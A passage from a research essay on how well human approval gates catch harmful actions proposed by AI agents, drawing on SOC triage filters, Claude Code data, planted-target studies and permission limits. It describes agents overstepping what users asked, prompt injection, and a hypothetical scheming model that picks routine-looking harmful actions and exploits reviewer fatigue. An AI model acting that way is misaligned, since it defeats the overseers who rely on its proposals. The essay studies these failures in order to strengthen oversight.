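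The base rate is even less certain than the miss rate. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figure doesn't measure how common such actions are among all requests.

### How ordinary a harmful proposal looks

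Some harmful proposals could be easier to catch than the alarms in the triage studies, because a proposal names the action, while an analyst reading an alert has to work out what happened from traces. An operator who would overlook an odd sign-in might well stop at a request to delete every user account.

In Yan's results, approval of the unrequested actions varied widely, from 21% to 88%. The results also show that an action can look more acceptable in context than in the abstract. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether the assistant should ever take certain actions. When actions they had said it should never take later came up as requests, participants in the policy group approved 24 of 56.

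The form of the request may matter too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. This suggests that users read plans more closely, but the two figures aren't directly comparable as measures of safety, because people often reject a plan when they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

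Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and some of the resulting actions are probably harder to spot than others. One reason is overeagerness, where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. Another is an honest mistake about what the action will affect. In one incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A reviewer would have seen an ordinary request to cancel a job. On a military network, an agent might similarly isolate the wrong one of two servers with nearly identical names.

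Software also has trouble with such cases. Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. People may not find the same cases hard, but the result fits the idea that a harmful action is harder to catch when it resembles what the user asked for.

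The third cause is prompt injection. An injected instruction may lead to an action unrelated to the agent's task, such as sending files to an unknown address, and a reviewer who knows the task could find that odd. A careful attacker would choose something that fits the task. Research on email suggests that this would work, since people's ability to detect a phishing message seems to depend on how closely it resembles their normal mail, according to *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?*

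The last cause is a model that pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it didn't see this in practice. Such a model could choose whichever harmful action looked most routine and wait until the reviewer had approved many similar requests. If it did, people would miss a larger share of its harmful proposals than of honest mistakes, but none of the studies behind these miss rates tested this.

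Software may block the most obviously harmful proposals before the operator sees them. That would make the network safer overall, but the harmful proposals that remained would be rarer and look more ordinary. The operator would probably miss a larger share of them, even when working just as carefully. An adversary may also deliberately add to the operator's workload.

### Firm predictions, directions and guesses

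The measured miss rates firmly predict that a person who reviews a long series of requests containing about ten harmful ones will usually approve at least one. If the decisions were independent, the chance would be 65% even at a miss rate of 0.1, half the lowest rate in the table. As a rough check, the formula predicts that nearly all 35 members of Yan's policy group would approve at least one overreaching action, and 33 did. The prediction would fail mainly if the harmful proposals were so alike that the reviewer judged them all the same way, or if the reviewer were far more accurate than the people in these studies. An equally firm prediction is that one person can't spend five minutes on each of 1,000 requests in a shift.

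The evidence supports a direction for several other effects, but not a size. The miss rate should rise when harmful proposals are rarer, sessions are longer or operators are under pressure to keep the mission moving. It should fall when harmful proposals are more conspicuous. For a steady stream of routine requests, the range of 0.2 to 0.4 is therefore more likely too low than too high. A trained operator who reviews a few proposals a day on a familiar network could have a miss rate below 0.2.

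Any specific figure for a military gate's miss rate or for the base rate of harmful proposals is a guess. So is any claim about how well operators would recognize an action that a model chose because it would look routine. The combined effect of rarity, fatigue and pressure to approve is also unknown, because no experiment has tested all three together on people whose job is to approve an agent's actions.

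## Which changes make a human gate catch more?

Researchers have proposed ways to shorten a reviewer's queue, make rare targets appear more often and reduce the share of them that the reviewer misses. The best evidence comes from SOCs, where filters shorten the alert queue, and from psychology laboratories, where planted targets help people find rare ones. Hardly anyone has tested these ideas at an approval gate.

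### Closing harmless alerts automatically

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a filter that the security company Sophos runs in a SOC serving many customers. The filter predicts whether an analyst would investigate a new alert, mainly from what analysts did with similar ones. For example, it calculates how often they investigated that type of alert for the same customer over the past day, week and month. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the filter closes the alert before anyone sees it. Other alerts go to the analysts with a threat score and the main reasons for it.

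Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its false negative rate, the share of alerts worth investigating that it closed, was 1.36%. Sophos estimated this by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. The errors came to less than one a week per customer, and in all but two cases the same security event set off other alerts that AACT kept.

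The 1.36% isn't comparable with the miss rates of 20% to 40% in the earlier experiments, because it measures disagreement with analysts. If an analyst checks a sampled alert and wrongly dismisses a real attack, AACT's decision to close the alert counts as correct. AACT also learns to repeat analysts' mistakes, and both of the events it missed completely resulted from alerts that analysts had mislabeled. If a whole team believed that one type of alert was never interesting, as some analysts in Eindhoven did, a filter like this would learn to close that type automatically.

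Some misses therefore move from the analyst to the filter, where they are harder to notice. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. Suppose analysts miss 20% of real attacks without a filter, and the filter wrongly closes alerts for 1.36% of real attacks. The SOC then catches more attacks only if analysts miss less than 18.9% of those that get past the filter (1 − 0.8 / 0.9864). That seems achievable, since they would have about two and a half times as long for each remaining alert. But Turcotte and colleagues found only that some measures of efficiency improved, such as the time to notify customers. They didn't measure whether analysts missed fewer attacks.

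Real attacks are still rare among the alerts that remain after filtering. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, removing 61% of the alerts raises that share only to about one in 4,000.

A filter can also remove more alerts by accepting more misses. On a public dataset from simulated networks, AACT removed 95% of alerts but wrongly closed 9% of those caused by attacks. Ndichu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing filters by how much they shorten the queue at a fixed miss rate. *REFINE* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, sets that rate at zero for high-risk alerts in the data used for tuning. The system met this target for four types of alert from a real industrial SOC, though it could still miss an attack unlike those in the tuning data.

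Some automated methods would make a human gate catch less. *CT0* (2026) tested an AI model that ranked groups of alerts for analysts who had time to review only a quarter of them. The model's top quarter contained 6% of the groups linked to attacks, compared with 42% when groups were ranked by alert count alone and about 25% expected from random selection. More complex AI systems can do better, but they take longer. Wei and colleagues reduced false positives from 24.9% to 14.2% by dividing the investigation among several AI agents, which raised the median time per alert from 45 to 152 seconds. They don't report a separate miss rate.

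Canale simulated a SOC where software could also act to contain attacks. With a simulated person reviewing every alert, the SOC contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. When a language model could isolate machines or close alerts by itself, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the workload to six reviews a day, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks. About two of the model's 16 daily actions were wrongful, such as isolating the machine of an engineer who was working on an incident. Requiring 95% confidence instead of 80% only reduced this to 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14.

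Automatically approving a routine request at a gate is the equivalent of closing a harmless alert. A filter trained on past approvals would learn to repeat the reviewers' wrong approvals, and each repetition would change the network. Two of Sophos's precautions would help: AACT doesn't train on its own decisions, and people keep checking a sample of the alerts it would have closed.

### Matching confidence scores to the cost of errors

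Many security tools show a confidence score, but a 30% chance of an attack doesn't tell an analyst whether to escalate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that takes the cost of each error into account. It first corrects the scores so that about 30% of the alerts with a score of 30% are real attacks. It then recommends escalating any alert whose score is at or above

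threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir compared three displays using recorded network traffic and two standard detection models.

| Display and escalation rule | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
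|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncorrected score, escalate at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Corrected score, escalate at 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

No analysts took part in the simulation, which assumed that people shown an uncorrected score would escalate only at 70% or above, and that people shown the new display would always follow its recommendation. The results therefore mainly show what happens when software lowers its threshold. The design also includes a safety rule that escalates "high uncertainty" alerts, but it had no effect because it covers scores from 45% to 55%, which are already well above the 9% threshold.

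The paper also describes a trial in which 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with each display. Parts of the description read as if recruitment had finished, but Chowdhury and Tanvir say they left the trial for future work because of limits on resources and ethics approval. Any improvement in human decisions is therefore untested, as it is for the Eindhoven support tool.

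Analysts may soon stop trusting such a display's recommendations, because about ten in 11 of the alerts that score just above 9% will be harmless. At a gate, the same formula would produce a recommendation to refuse a proposal that is 90% likely to be correct, if wrongful approvals do ten times the damage of wrongful refusals. The score could also be wrong when it matters most, because an attacker who makes a harmful proposal look routine may lower its score too.

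### Planting known test items

Airports have used planted targets for years through threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes targets more frequent, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not. But the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

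Wolfe and colleagues tested a different schedule, inserting a short burst of images into the middle of a long search for rare guns and knives. Half the images in the burst contained a target, and people learned after each one whether they had been right. They then found more of the rare targets. Caruso and colleagues explain that the burst made people expect targets more often, and that this expectation lasted into the following images.

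Becker and colleagues repeated this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. Some students also saw a burst of 50 extra images, half of which contained a T. Others saw 50 extra images scattered through the task, all containing a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the extra images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

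The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. Misses of the common letter fell from 29.5% to 21.1%, while misses of the less common one fell from 33.1% to 30.1%, which could be chance. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often.

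Planting only requests to delete accounts might therefore make operators better at catching deletions but no better at noticing data sent to an unknown address. Nobody can plant examples of an attack nobody has thought of. Planting a request is also riskier than planting a picture of a gun, because the software must reliably stop the action from running if the operator approves it.

Reviewing enough planted items could take a lot of time. The scattered images raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. If one request in a shift of 1,000 were harmful, reaching 25% would take about 332 planted harmful requests. Reviewing them would add almost two hours to the shift at 21 seconds each, the pace of the login volunteers who saw mostly false alarms. Fewer might be enough, but these experiments didn't test targets that rare.

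No published trial appears to have tested whether planting known attacks in a SOC's queue, or harmful proposals at a gate, makes reviewers catch more real ones. The Claude Code experiment in which 86% of testers let a dangerous command through did plant a test item, but only to measure the miss rate.

### Second reviewers and forced delays

Results from medicine are less encouraging for planted items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted items did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which working in pairs significantly reduced misses. Becker and colleagues note, however, that another experiment found no such benefit for rare targets.

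A second reviewer would also cause more refusals. Two people could review each request independently, with either able to refuse it. If they performed like the people who judged every action in Yan's experiment, approvals of actions outside the task would fall from 40% to 16%, and refusals of necessary actions would rise from about 6% to about 12%. Staff time would double, and the real improvement would be smaller because reviewers with shared habits would make some of the same mistakes.

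Reviewers could instead divide the work. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different type. At a gate, one reviewer could check whether an action would interrupt a service while another checked whether data would leave the network. In another experiment, letting people correct their last response reduced their tendency to miss rare targets. This suggests holding each approved action for a few seconds so the reviewer can cancel it.

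Forcing people to wait before they answer is less promising. Becker and colleagues report that a delay didn't eliminate the effect of rarity. Video recording made searchers better overall but didn't reduce the extra misses that rarity causes, so closer supervision may not solve that problem either.

### Checking whether reviewers are still reviewing

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes tracking signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Review times might fall while the approval rate stays the same, or the reviewer might disagree with the agent less often or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them.

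Fewer disagreements could also mean that the agent has improved. Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting the rise in approvals of AI-written code. Planted errors would help separate the two explanations. If a reviewer refuses fewer ordinary requests but still catches the planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If the reviewer starts missing planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a different task or retraining.

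They acknowledge that this kind of tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees. People may also adapt to whatever managers measure. An operator who knows that a commander checks the refusal rate could refuse a few harmless requests to look alert.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose several changes to staffing:

- **Rotation** would move people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The decline in attention within 20 minutes in the Air Force-sponsored study gives a reason to try it, but the right interval for a gate is unknown.
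- **Unaided practice** would have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The closest evidence comes from airports. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need recurrent training to keep their detection rates high, and international regulations require it. This supports regular practice in general, at the cost of hours away from the queue.
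- **Separating roles** would keep approval away from anyone who benefits from it. An operator whose commander judges them on how quickly the mission moves has a reason to approve. An independent approver wouldn't, but might know less about the mission and therefore refuse more correct actions.

Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, as the West Point cadets did. This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

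Developers could undermine all of these measures by training an agent on its reviewers' approvals. If tired reviewers accept confident summaries without checking them, the agent may learn to write such summaries more often. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approvals against a separate measure of review quality before training on them.

### Giving the agent fewer permissions

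An organization can also limit what the agent can do, so that less depends on approval. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing AI agents, recommend "least privilege", which means an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its current task and any increase requires explicit authorization. They would reserve human approval mainly for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, much like the designs that sort responses by risk. They also cite a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that attackers may deliberately cause approval fatigue.

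A permission limit works however tired the reviewer is. If an agent has no access to payment servers, it can't isolate one, however persuasive its explanation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts the files and network addresses the agent can reach. Users get a request only when the agent tries to go outside those limits. In the company's internal testing, this reduced permission requests by 84%. The same reduction would cut a shift of 1,000 requests to 160, giving an operator three minutes for each instead of 29 seconds.

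The limits take work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. The limits can also leave gaps. Anthropic's documentation on sandbox environments warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its designs because of failures along permitted network paths. Someone also has to choose the limits well. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own permission policies ended up with weaker protection.

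Narrow permissions suit a coding agent better than a defensive one, whose job is to change the network. A military unit might let an agent isolate up to five laptops an hour but no servers, with each laptop released automatically after a set time. This would limit the damage from one bad decision. But if an attacker reached 50 laptops in a few minutes, the agent would hit its limit almost immediately, and an operator would have to decide under pressure whether to raise it.

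A wrongful approval does less damage if the action can be undone and someone notices the mistake. Some network actions can't be undone, such as a shutdown that destroys evidence, a transfer of data to an outsider, or a deletion by an offensive agent like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE.

People would still need to approve irreversible actions, either one by one or before the mission starts. If permission limits left an operator with ten such decisions in an eight-hour shift, the operator could spend up to 48 minutes on each, long enough to find a server's owner and ask what depends on it. Adding a second reviewer would also take much less staff time for ten decisions than for 1,000.
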